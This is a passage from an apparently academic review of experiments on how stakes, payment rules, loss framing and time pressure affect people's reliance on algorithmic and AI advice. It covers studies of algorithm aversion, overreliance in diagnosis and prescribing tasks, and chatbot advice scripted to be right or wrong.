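Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested severity directly in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, and gave people a financial reason to choose the algorithm. In November 2020, they asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business that provides a service. Each student read one of six scenarios and chose whether an algorithm or a human expert should carry out the work. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. The experimenters drew from a pack of cards with those odds to decide whether the service succeeded, and paid the student €4 if it did. Choosing the human reduced a student's expected payment by €0.40.

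Before choosing, the students rated how serious the situation was, from 0 to 10. They rated reading MRI scans (9.42 on average), a driving service (8.88) and assessing criminal case files (8.68) as most serious, followed by choosing recipes (7.87), matchmaking (6.33) and weather forecasting (5.52). Students chose the algorithm in 50.7% of cases in the three serious scenarios and 70.8% in the other three (p = 0.014). The chance of choosing it fell by about 3.9 percentage points with each extra point of perceived seriousness (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). Filiz and colleagues had expected serious consequences to make people think harder and pick the better option, the opposite of this result, as the cost-benefit account would also predict.

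The researchers acknowledge that their scenarios differed in more than seriousness. To look for other explanations, they tried all ten ways of dividing the six scenarios into two groups of three. Only the division by seriousness produced a significant difference at the 5% level, although a division by how widely people already use the technology came close (p = 0.056). This evidence for seriousness is weaker than it looks, because the ten divisions rearrange the same six results. Weather forecasting, for instance, counts as both the least serious task and one of the most automated, so a strong preference for algorithmic forecasts would make both factors look important.

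Linking each student's choice to their own rating of seriousness does not remove the problem. The experimenters did not assign those ratings at random, and a student might rate the criminal scenario as more serious because they dislike the idea of algorithms in court. Students may also have interpreted the stated success rates differently across scenarios. A 70% success rate sounds poor but tolerable for a recipe service, but frightening for a driverless car, which would fail on three journeys in ten. Some students may have doubted the figures, and others may have been willing to give up €0.40 to avoid handing a criminal case to a computer.

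### Severity varied within one story

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, corrected the main weakness by giving all participants the same story. In spring 2024, 150 students at the same university imagined making a complex decision as managers of a large company. They could follow a management consultant, who was right in 60% of such cases, or a computer program, which was right in 70%. Half read that the decision would change turnover and profit only minimally, and half read that success would bring significant gains and failure could threaten the company's existence. Participants in both groups earned €1 for a successful decision.

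When the stakes were low, 13 out of 75 students (17.3%) chose the consultant, compared with 23 out of 75 (30.7%) when the stakes were high. The difference of about 13 percentage points is in the same direction as in 2023 but is statistically borderline (p = 0.056). A rough 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 27 points, so the true effect could be large or negligible.

Filiz and colleagues found a clearer result among the 99 business students, of whom 11.5% chose the consultant in the minor version and 36.2% in the serious one (p = 0.008). They suggest that business students may be more familiar with such decisions. But subtracting this group from the full sample shows that the other 51 students leaned slightly the other way, with 7 of 23 choosing the consultant in the minor version and 6 of 28 in the serious one. Subgroups this small can differ by chance, so the overall result remains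 borderline despite the clearer difference among business students.

Fewer students chose the human adviser overall in 2024 (24%) than in 2020 (39%). The task, the payment and the human adviser all differed between the two years, so the drop does not show whether attitudes to AI changed.

Other studies have found no such avoidance. Filiz and colleagues cite earlier work by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, who varied the harm caused by an algorithm's mistake, such as wrongly denying someone a job or a loan. The amount of harm did not affect how strongly people wanted the algorithm improved. In January 2025, *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reported two preregistered experiments in which a human judge and an AI disagreed about a criminal case. Participants were as likely to defer to the AI as to the judge, even though a criminal verdict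 is a serious decision. One suggested reason is that people value objectivity in criminal trials and expect an AI to provide it. Another is that seeing two conflicting opinions makes people consider the case instead of just picking the adviser they prefer.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, challenges the idea that people are generally prejudiced against algorithms. In a preregistered online experiment, participants judged answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. The experiment did not vary stakes, but it suggests that people who can inspect an answer may care less about its source than people who have to choose a source in advance.

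This distinction may also explain why these results seem to conflict with Johnson's, in which participants who had more to lose relied too much on AI recommendations. Filiz's students could turn to a human expert, while Johnson's participants had only their own judgment as an alternative. People who are nervous about a decision might prefer a human expert to an AI, but still prefer an AI to their own judgment. Johnson also gave participants a larger bonus to lose, whereas Filiz raised the stakes only for an imaginary company.

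Ratings and choices can also diverge. Bo and colleagues found this when they repeated two classic experiments with language models as the participants. In mid-2024, all eight models they tested rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, by an average of 5 to 31 points out of 100. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm, and asked them to bet on one. Most models favoured the algorithm, often even when it had been right only half the time and the human 90% of the time. By January 2026, newer models rated the two roughly equally on trust and chose the more accurate predictor more often. These results aren't evidence about people, but they do mean that researchers who use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants could get a different answer from each generation of models.

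### Crossing the factors in one domain

Researchers can separate the effects of two factors with a factorial design, which writes every combination of them into versions of the same story. *Highly-automated job interviews* (Langer, König and Papathanasiou, 2019) used a two-by-two design to follow up M. K. Lee's 2018 finding that people object more to automated decisions about hiring than about work schedules. Because hiring and scheduling differ in many ways, Langer and colleagues varied the stakes within job interviews alone. Their 123 participants watched a video of an interview conducted by either a virtual interviewer or a human on a video call. The interview was either a real selection interview (high stakes) or a training exercise (low stakes).

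Participants found the automated interviews less fair and less personal, which reduced their overall acceptance. When the stakes were high, automation also left people less sure how to react and feeling less in control. This second result is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, and a study that used only selection interviews could not have detected it. However, the experiment measured acceptance among people watching an interview, not reliance among people making a decision.

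Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, show how a factorial design can separate confounded effects. They first asked 170 people how important it was that an AI could explain its decisions in 20 real applications, from reviewing parole to organising photographs. People wanted explanations more when the stakes were high, and also when the AI was allocating something scarce. But nearly all the applications that involved scarcity had high stakes and none had low stakes, so the two effects could not be separated, the same problem as with stakes and urgency in the six-scenario survey.

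The list of real applications lacked some combinations of stakes and scarcity, so it could not show whether each factor mattered separately. The researchers then wrote scenarios that included the missing combinations. For each of five applications, including vaccine allocation, hiring and standby seats on flights, 84 people read four versions that crossed high or low stakes with high or low scarcity. High stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.33 standard deviations and high scarcity raised it by 0.19, and the effect of each did not depend on the level of the other.

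When Nussberger and colleagues made participants choose between explanations and accuracy, most gave up explanations, and they did so more readily when the stakes were high. The rankings of explanations for loans and medical results do not measure this trade-off, because participants there never had to give up anything for the explanation they preferred.

Testing all three factors at two levels each requires eight versions of one story (2 × 2 × 2). Suppose medical students imagine checking a scan that AI software has labelled wrongly. The scan is for a teaching archive or a patient awaiting treatment (stakes), the students check it for blur or a tumour (expertise), and they have a whole afternoon or two minutes (time pressure). The percentages below are invented to illustrate the design.

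| Stakes | Required expertise | Time | Students who accept the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | ample | 30% |
| high | low | ample | 20% |
| low | high | ample | 45% |
| high | high | ample | 45% |
| low | low | short | 40% |
| high | low | short | 30% |
| low | high | short | 55% |
| high | high | short | 55% |

The average effect of a factor is the mean overreliance in the four versions where it is high (or time is short) minus the mean in the other four. High stakes reduce overreliance by 5 percentage points, from 42.5% to 37.5%. High required expertise increases it by 20 points, and short time increases it by 10. Stakes and required expertise also interact, since high stakes reduce overreliance by 10 points when anyone can check the image but have no effect when only a specialist can.

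Less complete designs would give misleading results here. A researcher who compared only the first version with the last, much as one might compare a film recommendation with a medical emergency, would see overreliance rise from 30% to 55%. The researcher might attribute this increase to higher stakes, but higher stakes do not increase overreliance in any pair of matching versions. Another researcher who raised stakes and urgency together, as in the comparison of the refused loan with a film, would find 30% in both groups and conclude that neither factor mattered, when their effects had cancelled out.

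The design uses participants efficiently because each person contributes to all three comparisons. With 698 people, only about 87 would read each version, but every average effect would compare 349 people with another 349. Interactions are harder to detect, because estimating the difference between two effects as precisely as a single average effect takes about four times as many participants.

Researchers would still have to check that each change of wording altered only one perception. Readers may assume that a patient who might have cancer needs an answer immediately, even if the story allows a whole afternoon. To detect such problems, researchers would run a pilot study that collects ratings of stakes, required expertise and urgency for all eight versions. If the patient's illness also raised the ratings for urgency, they could add to the story that treatment will not begin for two weeks.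 Some combinations need an added explanation to be believable. For example, a two-minute limit for an archive image makes sense if the archive is about to close for new entries.

Results also depend on whether each person reads one version of a scenario or several. Nussberger and colleagues tested the choice between accuracy and explanation both ways. Stakes changed preferences by 0.12 standard deviations among 112 people who each saw all four versions, but by only 0.06 among 1,344 people who each saw one. Seeing several versions makes the difference obvious, and participants may also guess what the researcher is looking for. People who see only one version have little to compare it with, which may be one reason described stakes sometimes appear to make no difference.

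A factorial scenario would measure reliance only if participants received specific recommendations, some right and some wrong. Even then, the harm would be hypothetical, and participants could take longer than the two minutes described in the scenario. The experiment could show which described feature changes people's decisions, but researchers would have to add real losses and deadlines to find out whether people behave the same way under those conditions.

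## Stakes made real with money and risk

Many experimenters make stakes real by offering money that depends on how well people decide. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers, published up to 2023, on experiments in which online workers made decisions with an AI's help. Of these, 52 mentioned bonuses. Without a bonus, a participant who accepts every recommendation without reading it earns as much as one who checks them all, and finishes sooner.

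### Rules for earning a bonus

The value of getting one decision right depends on the rule for earning the bonus as well as on its size. These examples come from experiments that Kaur and colleagues reviewed:

| Rule | Example | Value of one right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per answer | $0.05 for each correct label | $0.05 |
| Reward and penalty | $0.05 gained if right, $0.02 lost if wrong | $0.07 more than a wrong one |
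| Accuracy threshold | $5 for accuracy above 65% | anything from nothing to $5 |
| Random draw | $1 if one prediction, picked at random, is right | $1 ÷ number of predictions, on average |

When participants must reach a threshold score to earn a bonus, how much a decision is worth depends on their score so far. Someone who needs 36 right answers out of 40 and knows she has already made five mistakes has no financial reason to check the remaining cases.

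Penalties matter most when participants may decline to answer. If a right answer earns an amount *a*, a wrong one costs an amount *b*, and declining costs nothing, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). This threshold is 29% for a reward of $0.05 and a penalty of $0.02, and 50% when the reward and penalty are equal.

Researchers rarely explain how they chose the size of a bonus, and only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how payment may have affected the results. In one experiment, varying the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model, but the researchers tested only a limited range.

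Changing the payment rule can change behaviour even if the maximum payment stays the same. In Holstein and colleagues' photograph-labelling experiment, every group could earn up to £1.80. On images that people usually label better than the AI, the group offered a bonus for solving low-confidence images got 57.3% right, compared with 49.9% for the group without a bonus. On images where the AI was usually better, the bonus group accepted the AI's answer less often (52.3% against 73.4%), which looks like underreliance. Yet it labelled more of those images correctly (87.1% against 81.4%), perhaps because some people still entered the AI's answer themselves.

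### Losing money and failing to gain it

Loss aversion is the tendency to dislike losing a sum more than one enjoys gaining it. It is hard to study with money an experimenter has just handed over, because people may gamble more freely with a windfall. Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, therefore had 200 students first earn their money by matching letters to numbers for 50 rounds.

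Half of the students then received €5 in banknotes and faced an investment decision that could cost them €3. They could leave the decision to an algorithm, with a 30% risk of loss, or to a human expert, with a 40% risk. The other students received €2 and could gain €3, with a 70% chance through the algorithm and 60% through the expert. Everyone ended up with either €2 or €5. In both groups, the expected payment was €4.10 with the algorithm and €3.80 with the expert.

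Bizer and colleagues found that 91% of students who could gain money chose the algorithm, compared with only 77% of those who could lose it (p = 0.007). They had expected the fear of loss to push people towards the better option. Loss may not be the only cause of the difference, because one group had also earned more than twice as much as the other for the same work.

Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, found the opposite in several studies of delegation. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred a human assistant to an AI, even after seeing that the AI performed better. When poor performance cost them money, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The researchers found this difference across tasks of varying complexity and incentives of varying size, and they attribute it to greater awareness of the situation.

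In both sets of experiments, the threat of loss moved choices closer to an even split. Bizer's students started out strongly preferring the algorithm, while Bockstedt and Buckman's participants started out strongly preferring the human. Losses may have made people less sure of the option they would otherwise have favoured, though neither team tested this. Like the scenario studies, these experiments measured which helper people chose, not how much they relied on specific advice.

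### More overreliance under higher stakes

Johnson's experiment on an invented disease measured reliance. *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?* (Johnson, 2025) first reported it, and *Raising the Stakes* (2026) added further analyses. The patients were "Blockies", computer-generated animals made of blocks. A Blocky was sick if its X-ray showed at least two of four symptoms, such as a strongly bent spine or stretched arms. The rule is easy to learn but hard to apply, because healthy Blockies can have one symptom and most have some bend in the spine.

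The recommendations came from a real image classifier trained on 40,000 of these pictures. It was about 90% accurate on pictures similar to its training set. For the test images, Johnson used animals in more extreme postures, which caused more errors, and the AI was right on 28 of 40.

Participants received £5 for taking part and could earn a bonus. The two groups differed in several ways:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
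|---|---|---|
| Disease | mild, with simple, low-risk treatment | life-threatening, with invasive, costly treatment |
| Maximum bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | at least 75% | above 90% |
| Accuracy needed for part of it | above 60% | at least 75% |
| Reminders during diagnosis | none | harm of misdiagnosis and bonus rule |

Everyone read a tutorial and practised on 20 images, seeing both the AI's recommendation and the correct diagnosis. They then diagnosed the 40 test images, first alone and later with the AI's recommendations. Afterwards Johnson revealed that the bonus rules had been a deception and offered everyone £4.50.

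Johnson recruited 60 people and excluded seven who finished in under 20 minutes and one whose data were corrupted. This left 24 in the low-stakes group and 28 in the high-stakes group. Excluding fast participants could have made the groups less alike if low stakes led more people to rush.

AI advice made both groups more accurate and faster, but it sped up the high-stakes group less. The groups had taken about the same time per image when working alone, but with advice the high-stakes group took longer than the other group (d = 0.44, a medium-sized difference). Despite the extra time, the high-stakes group was no more accurate overall. It also gave more wrong answers on the 12 images where the AI was wrong (r = 0.27), although Johnson had predicted that higher stakes would make people better at rejecting wrong advice.

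### How far Johnson's result can be trusted

The story, bonus, accuracy thresholds and reminders all differed between the groups, so any of the four could explain the result. A participant who accepted all the AI's recommendations would have got 70% right, which met the threshold for part of the bonus in the low-stakes group but would have earned nothing in the high-stakes group.

Participants could have noticed this, because the AI was also right on 70% of the practice images. Those who did had more reason to overrule it when the stakes were high, yet the high-stakes group followed wrong advice more often. Others may have overestimated the AI and thought they needed its help to reach 90%. In that case, the demanding target could have caused the overreliance even without the story about a deadly disease.

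It is also unclear whether the high-stakes group felt that more was at stake. Asked how important accurate diagnosis was, both groups gave a median answer of 5, and their ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.69). The question was too insensitive to serve as a manipulation check, because most of the low-stakes group gave ratings so high that the other group had little room to exceed them. Johnson treats the longer decision times as better evidence that the high-stakes group cared more. But that group took no longer when participants worked alone, even though the story and the bonus also applied in that round.

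The statistical evidence is weak too. If Johnson calculated r in the usual way, a value of 0.27 among 52 people is almost exactly at the conventional 5% significance threshold. The groups differed on only one of the four performance measures. Even if the true effect is as large as the measured one, an experiment of this size would detect it only about half the time.

The difference in RSR, which excludes images that participants had also misdiagnosed without help, had a p value of 0.054, just above the significance threshold. The two results are nearly equal in strength, and both leave real doubt about whether the effect exists.

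The 2026 paper also examined whether spending longer on a case helped. When stakes were low, more time was associated with 3.09 times the odds of a good decision. When stakes were high, the odds ratio was about 0.99 (3.09 multiplied by 0.32, the interaction between time and stakes). For a participant with a 50% chance of deciding well, the same extra time would correspond to a 76% chance under low stakes and a 50% chance under high stakes.

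Extra time thus stopped helping when the stakes were raised, but this doesn't show that it did harm, which would require a product clearly below 1. Participants also chose how long to spend on each image, and may have spent longest on the ones that confused them. For example, the high-stakes group may have spent a long time on cases it couldn't solve, while the low-stakes group saved its time for cases it could.

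### Wrong advice and the option to decline

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested stakes with far more people and with advice that was almost always wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose partly because it usually got these questions wrong.

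The first two experiments did not pay participants for accuracy. Without AI, participants declined 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other. With AI available on request, they declined 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments added stakes for half of the participants, who gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. These sums are tiny, but the basic payment was only £0.30. In the first experiment, the researchers explained the payment once and asked participants after each question how confident they were. In the second, they repeated the payment reminder at every question and dropped the confidence ratings. In the third, they also made the advice appear automatically.

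| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment explained once (812 people)** | | | | |
| Said "I don't know" | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| Advice requests (out of 6) | – | – | 5.44 | 4.93 |
| **Reminders (843 people)** | | | | |
| Said "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
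| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Advice requests (out of 6) | – | – | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| **Reminders, automatic advice (853 people)** | | | | |
| Said "I don't know" | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Answered correctly | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

With money at stake, participants who had access to AI asked for advice less often and answered more questions correctly. Both changes were statistically significant wherever the researchers measured them. But these participants still did much worse than people without AI. Shaw and Nave (2026) likewise found that incentives did not eliminate the harm from wrong AI answers.

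Two of the AI's 18 answers could be marked correct. The researchers had saved three answers to each question and showed one at random. One answer gave the turtle in *Momo* as green and another gave the football uniform as white with dark blue trim, and the scoring rules accepted "green" and "white". A participant who copied every answer could therefore expect to score up to 11%. Participants with AI and no stakes scored between 7% and 11%, about what copying would produce.

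People earned as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one, so they could expect to gain by answering only if their chance of being right was above 50%. People with access to AI who had money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimates they were usually right to answer. But they lost about $0.36 to $0.39 on average over the six questions, while declining every question would have cost them nothing. A penalty can discourage guessing only if people know they are guessing, and the AI's answers seem to have kept them from realizing it.

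People without AI did not follow the payment rule closely either. Their average confidence was 37.7 when money was at stake, yet they declined 21% of the questions. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking for a confidence rating had encouraged guessing. When they removed the ratings and added reminders, the share of questions declined rose to 41%.

### The interaction that did not appear

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that this increase would be smaller when AI was available. The interaction between AI access and stakes was not significant in any of the three experiments (p = 0.312, 0.506 and 0.784). They conclude that the two factors affected people's willingness to decline to answer largely independently.

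A smaller interaction between stakes and AI advice remains possible. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an effect 11 points smaller with AI to one 5 points larger.

The conclusion also depends on whether one compares absolute or proportional changes. In the same experiment, stakes multiplied the share of "I don't know" answers by more than four among people with AI (from 1.7% to 7.8%) but by only about 1.3 among people without it (from 31.7% to 40.7%). The proportional effect was therefore larger with AI, the reverse of the prediction. On either comparison, people with AI rarely declined to answer.

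In the two experiments with reminders, stakes and AI access interacted in their effect on accuracy. Stakes improved accuracy only among people with AI, who had wrong advice to reject.

### Why higher stakes had opposite effects

When they had more to lose, Johnson's participants followed wrong advice more often, whereas people in the film experiments asked for less advice and made fewer mistakes. If Johnson's effect is real, the results may differ partly because the film questions were easier to check. Someone who remembers the red and white uniforms can immediately reject "yellow", but someone studying a Blocky may be unable to tell an ordinary bend in the spine from a strong one, even with all the evidence on the screen. People in the film experiments also took part online and may have looked up answers, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether they did.

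This fits the cost-benefit account and the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where higher pay reduced overreliance on AI in a task where anyone could check the answer. However, Johnson's low-stakes group made better decisions when they spent longer, so the images were not impossible to judge. Difficulty alone can't explain why the same kind of effort didn't help the high-stakes group.

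The option to decline to answer explains part of the difference. When AI advice appeared automatically, stakes reduced wrong answers to the film questions from about 92% to 79%. Roughly half of that drop came from more correct answers and half from more "I don't know" responses. Johnson's participants had to choose "sick" or "healthy", so anyone who distrusted a recommendation but could not judge the image had to accept it or guess.

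Whether people request the advice probably matters less. Stakes cut requests for film advice by up to 14%, and people can't copy a wrong answer they don't see, whereas Johnson's participants saw a recommendation on every image in the second round. But stakes improved accuracy by about as much when the film advice appeared automatically (7 percentage points) as when people had to ask for it (5 to 7 points), so stakes must also have made people more willing to reject advice they had already seen.

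How often the advice is wrong makes a larger difference. The film experiments included hardly any correct advice, so they could not measure underreliance. Almost any move away from the AI's advice was an improvement, and a participant who distrusted everything would have looked like a good judge. Johnson's AI was right 70% of the time, so overruling it indiscriminately would have lost many correct diagnoses. Participants who cared more about accuracy might reasonably have relied on it more and therefore accepted more of its mistakes. They should then also have accepted more of its correct advice, but Johnson found no significant difference in how often they did.

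Paying people for accuracy can make them rely more on good advice. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) asked almost 1,500 people to estimate the prices of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. After making their own estimates, about two-thirds of them saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs. The algorithm was far more accurate than people's first guesses. Participants who were paid for individual performance or competed for a prize spent longer on the task and moved further towards the algorithm's estimate than those on fixed pay. Those on performance pay closed roughly an extra tenth of the gap between their own estimate and the algorithm's.

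This increase in reliance was sensible, but it did not significantly reduce the error in people's final estimates. Greiner and colleagues, who published the final version in January 2026, suspect that large differences between individuals hid any improvement. An early abstract, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, contrasts the increased reliance with experiments from 1986 and 1990, in which financial incentives seemed to make people work harder on their own judgments and use a helpful decision aid less. People who want to be right can therefore rely on advice more or less, depending partly on whether they believe they can do better themselves.

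Researchers could test these explanations with Johnson's images. They could vary the bonus and the severity of the disease separately, keep the accuracy threshold the same, and let half the participants answer "I can't tell". They could also compare an AI that is right on 28 of the 40 images with one that is right on only 12. If high stakes increased overreliance only when participants had to give a diagnosis, being unable to decline would be a likely cause. If high stakes increased it only with the more accurate AI, participants would probably be deferring to advice they had some reason to trust.

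## Deadlines and visible timers

On the cost-benefit account, deadlines should make people check AI advice less. Whether researchers detect this effect depends partly on how they impose the deadline.

| Kind of deadline | What happens to a late answer | Consequence for the results |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | people can't give one | some answers are missing |
| Bonus only for answers in time | it counts but earns no bonus | people can give up the bonus and take longer |
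| Recommended time | it counts in full | pressure depends on how much people mind overrunning |

A hard cut-off guarantees that people hurry, but researchers then have to decide how to score the missing answers. Marking them wrong lowers accuracy even if the answers people finished are as good as before. Leaving them out removes the hardest cases and the most careful people from the data. Researchers can instead give a bonus for prompt answers or penalize slow ones, as Lieder and colleagues did when they deducted points for slow predictions about a bus. People can then still take longer on a case if they think it is worth losing the bonus or points.

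A time limit on the whole session also creates pressure, even when no timer is visible. If people have 20 minutes to finish as many cases as possible, each minute they spend on one case leaves less time for the others.

### Prescribing for aliens against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues combined a recommended time with a fixed session in a study whose final paper was published in March 2024. Participants played doctors prescribing medicines to aliens, and the rules sometimes linked symptoms to a medicine through an intermediate symptom such as low blood pressure. A simulated AI gave a medicine and the intermediate symptom, so people could check the reasoning against the rules. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its average score was 70%, with half marks for the inferior medicine.

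People in the timed condition saw two clocks. One counted down the rest of the shift, and the other counted down 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers, but people could keep going. People in the untimed condition saw neither clock, though their shifts were just as long.

Some participants had no AI, some received advice-first help, and some received decide-first help. Those with decide-first help had a recommended 20 seconds to revise their first answer. A mixed group received one of these three conditions at random for each alien. In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on in every other shift. In the second, 316 new people worked a single 20-minute shift, either with or without the clocks.

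Each cell below gives the average score, the average time per alien and, where there was advice, the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed (overreliance).

| Help | Experiment 1, no timer | Experiment 1, timer | Experiment 2, no timer | Experiment 2, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58%, 63 s | 59%, 41 s | 66%, 86 s | 51%, 44 s |
| Advice-first | 74%, 48 s, 51% | 72%, 39 s, 56% | 77%, 76 s, 41% | 74%, 41 s, 59% |
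| Decide-first | 75%, 65 s, 37% | 75%, 56 s, 42% | 79%, 79 s, 36% | 76%, 55 s, 44% |
| Mixed | 70%, 61 s, 59% | 65%, 44 s, 65% | 73%, 76 s, 50% | 73%, 54 s, 44% |

In the first experiment, the timer raised overreliance on advice-first help by 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). In the second, the increase was 18 points (p = 0.008).

### Why the second experiment gave a different answer

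The number of participants doesn't explain the difference. The second experiment had twice as many, but everyone in the first worked under both timer settings, so both experiments had about 46 people for each kind of help under each setting. Comparing people with themselves, as the first experiment did, also usually makes an effect easier to detect, because it removes the differences between individuals.

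Here it hid the effect, because people who had worked under a timer kept their new habits after the timer was removed. After a timed shift, participants who had begun without a timer worked about as fast in their next untimed shift as they had under the timer. Overreliance in the first shift also predicted overreliance in the other three if the first shift was timed (p = 0.006), but not if it was untimed (p = 0.64).

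Half of the participants in the first experiment started without a timer, but only the first of their two untimed shifts came before any time pressure. The other half started with a timer, so both of their untimed shifts came after it. This means only about a quarter of the untimed shifts came from people who had not yet been hurried. If time pressure raises overreliance by 18 points and the habit persists in full, the rise in the first experiment should have been about 4.5 points, and it was 5. The close match is partly luck, because each average has a standard error of about 5 points, but this rough calculation shows that the two results don't conflict.

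Randomising the order of the shifts can't solve this problem, because timed shifts influence untimed ones more than the reverse. Researchers can avoid it by testing each person in only one setting, as Swaroop and colleagues did in their second experiment, or by comparing only each person's first shift.

Habits also persisted when the kind of help changed. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, used the same puzzles with a timer for everyone. Participants started with a random mix of help, and some then switched to a selection tailored to how much they overrelied. Among the half who overrelied less, those who switched after 10 minutes later followed 22% of wrong recommendations, compared with 41% for those who switched after about 6 minutes. The researchers suggest that those who switched earlier had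 too little time to learn to verify the advice before the help changed. This explanation is tentative because it rests on an exploratory comparison between two experiments, but it is another reason to be careful about sessions in which conditions change midway.

### How much the timer mattered

The 18-point rise has a rough 95% confidence interval of 7 to 29 points, so the true rise could be modest or very large. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a small 2026 pathology experiment, average reliance on AI advice rose modestly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54.

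It is less clear that asking people to decide before seeing the AI's advice protects them from time pressure. Among people with a timer, those who saw the advice first overrelied on it more than those who decided first (p = 0.04), while there was no significant difference among people without a timer. The timer raised overreliance by 18 points in the advice-first group and 8 points in the decide-first group, but the difference between these increases is too uncertain to rule out zero (roughly −7 to 27 points).

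Without a timer, people in the mixed group overrelied on advice-first help more than people who received it for every alien did (p = 0.001). Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, because the mixed group got this help only some of the time. The effect did not appear with a timer, perhaps because time pressure had already raised overreliance among people who always had advice first.

Overreliance rose by 18 points, but the average score fell by only 3. The AI's advice was wrong or inferior for 40% of the aliens, so people followed bad advice on about 7 more aliens in every 100. About half of these answers still earned half marks, so the average score would have fallen by only about 5 points even if people would otherwise have chosen the best medicine every time.

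With a timer, people who had advice-first help worked almost twice as fast. At the average speeds in the table, they would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with about 16 without a timer. Participants were supposed to treat as many patients as they could, so by that standard the timed group did better. Trading accuracy for speed would be a bad choice if a wrong prescription did serious harm, but here it only lost a mark.

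### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied advice that people had to ask for. Participants answered seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

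Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's since-replaced GPT-4o, as often as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with a short, confident explanation. The results therefore depend on a scripted error rate of about one in two, which is far higher than most people would expect, and not on how often GPT-4o itself makes mistakes.

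Study 1 tested 359 people in a laboratory with no time limit. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those who could use it answered 71.0% correctly when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although half of its answers were wrong.

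Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many people give the same wrong answers without it. Participants did not record a first answer, so nobody can tell who changed their mind. Overall accuracy allows a rough estimate. It fell by 14.3 percentage points on puzzles where the chatbot's advice was faulty, although people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, about 27 of every 100 consultations led to a wrong answer where the person would otherwise have been right.

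### The chatbot with a 30-second limit

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people a hard limit of 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 people no limit, and counted unanswered puzzles as wrong. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly chosen puzzle, which was used to measure how well they did alone. Study 3 had no time limit. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 got neither bonuses nor feedback.

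The table counts people as following the chatbot only on puzzles where they opened it. Frequent users are those who opened it at least twice.

| | Study 2, no limit | Study 2, 30 seconds | Study 3, no bonus or feedback | Study 3, bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
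| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Frequent users' right answers, accurate chatbot | 80.0% | 71.3% | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| Frequent users' right answers, faulty chatbot | 20.4% | 12.1% | 26.8% | 40.6% |

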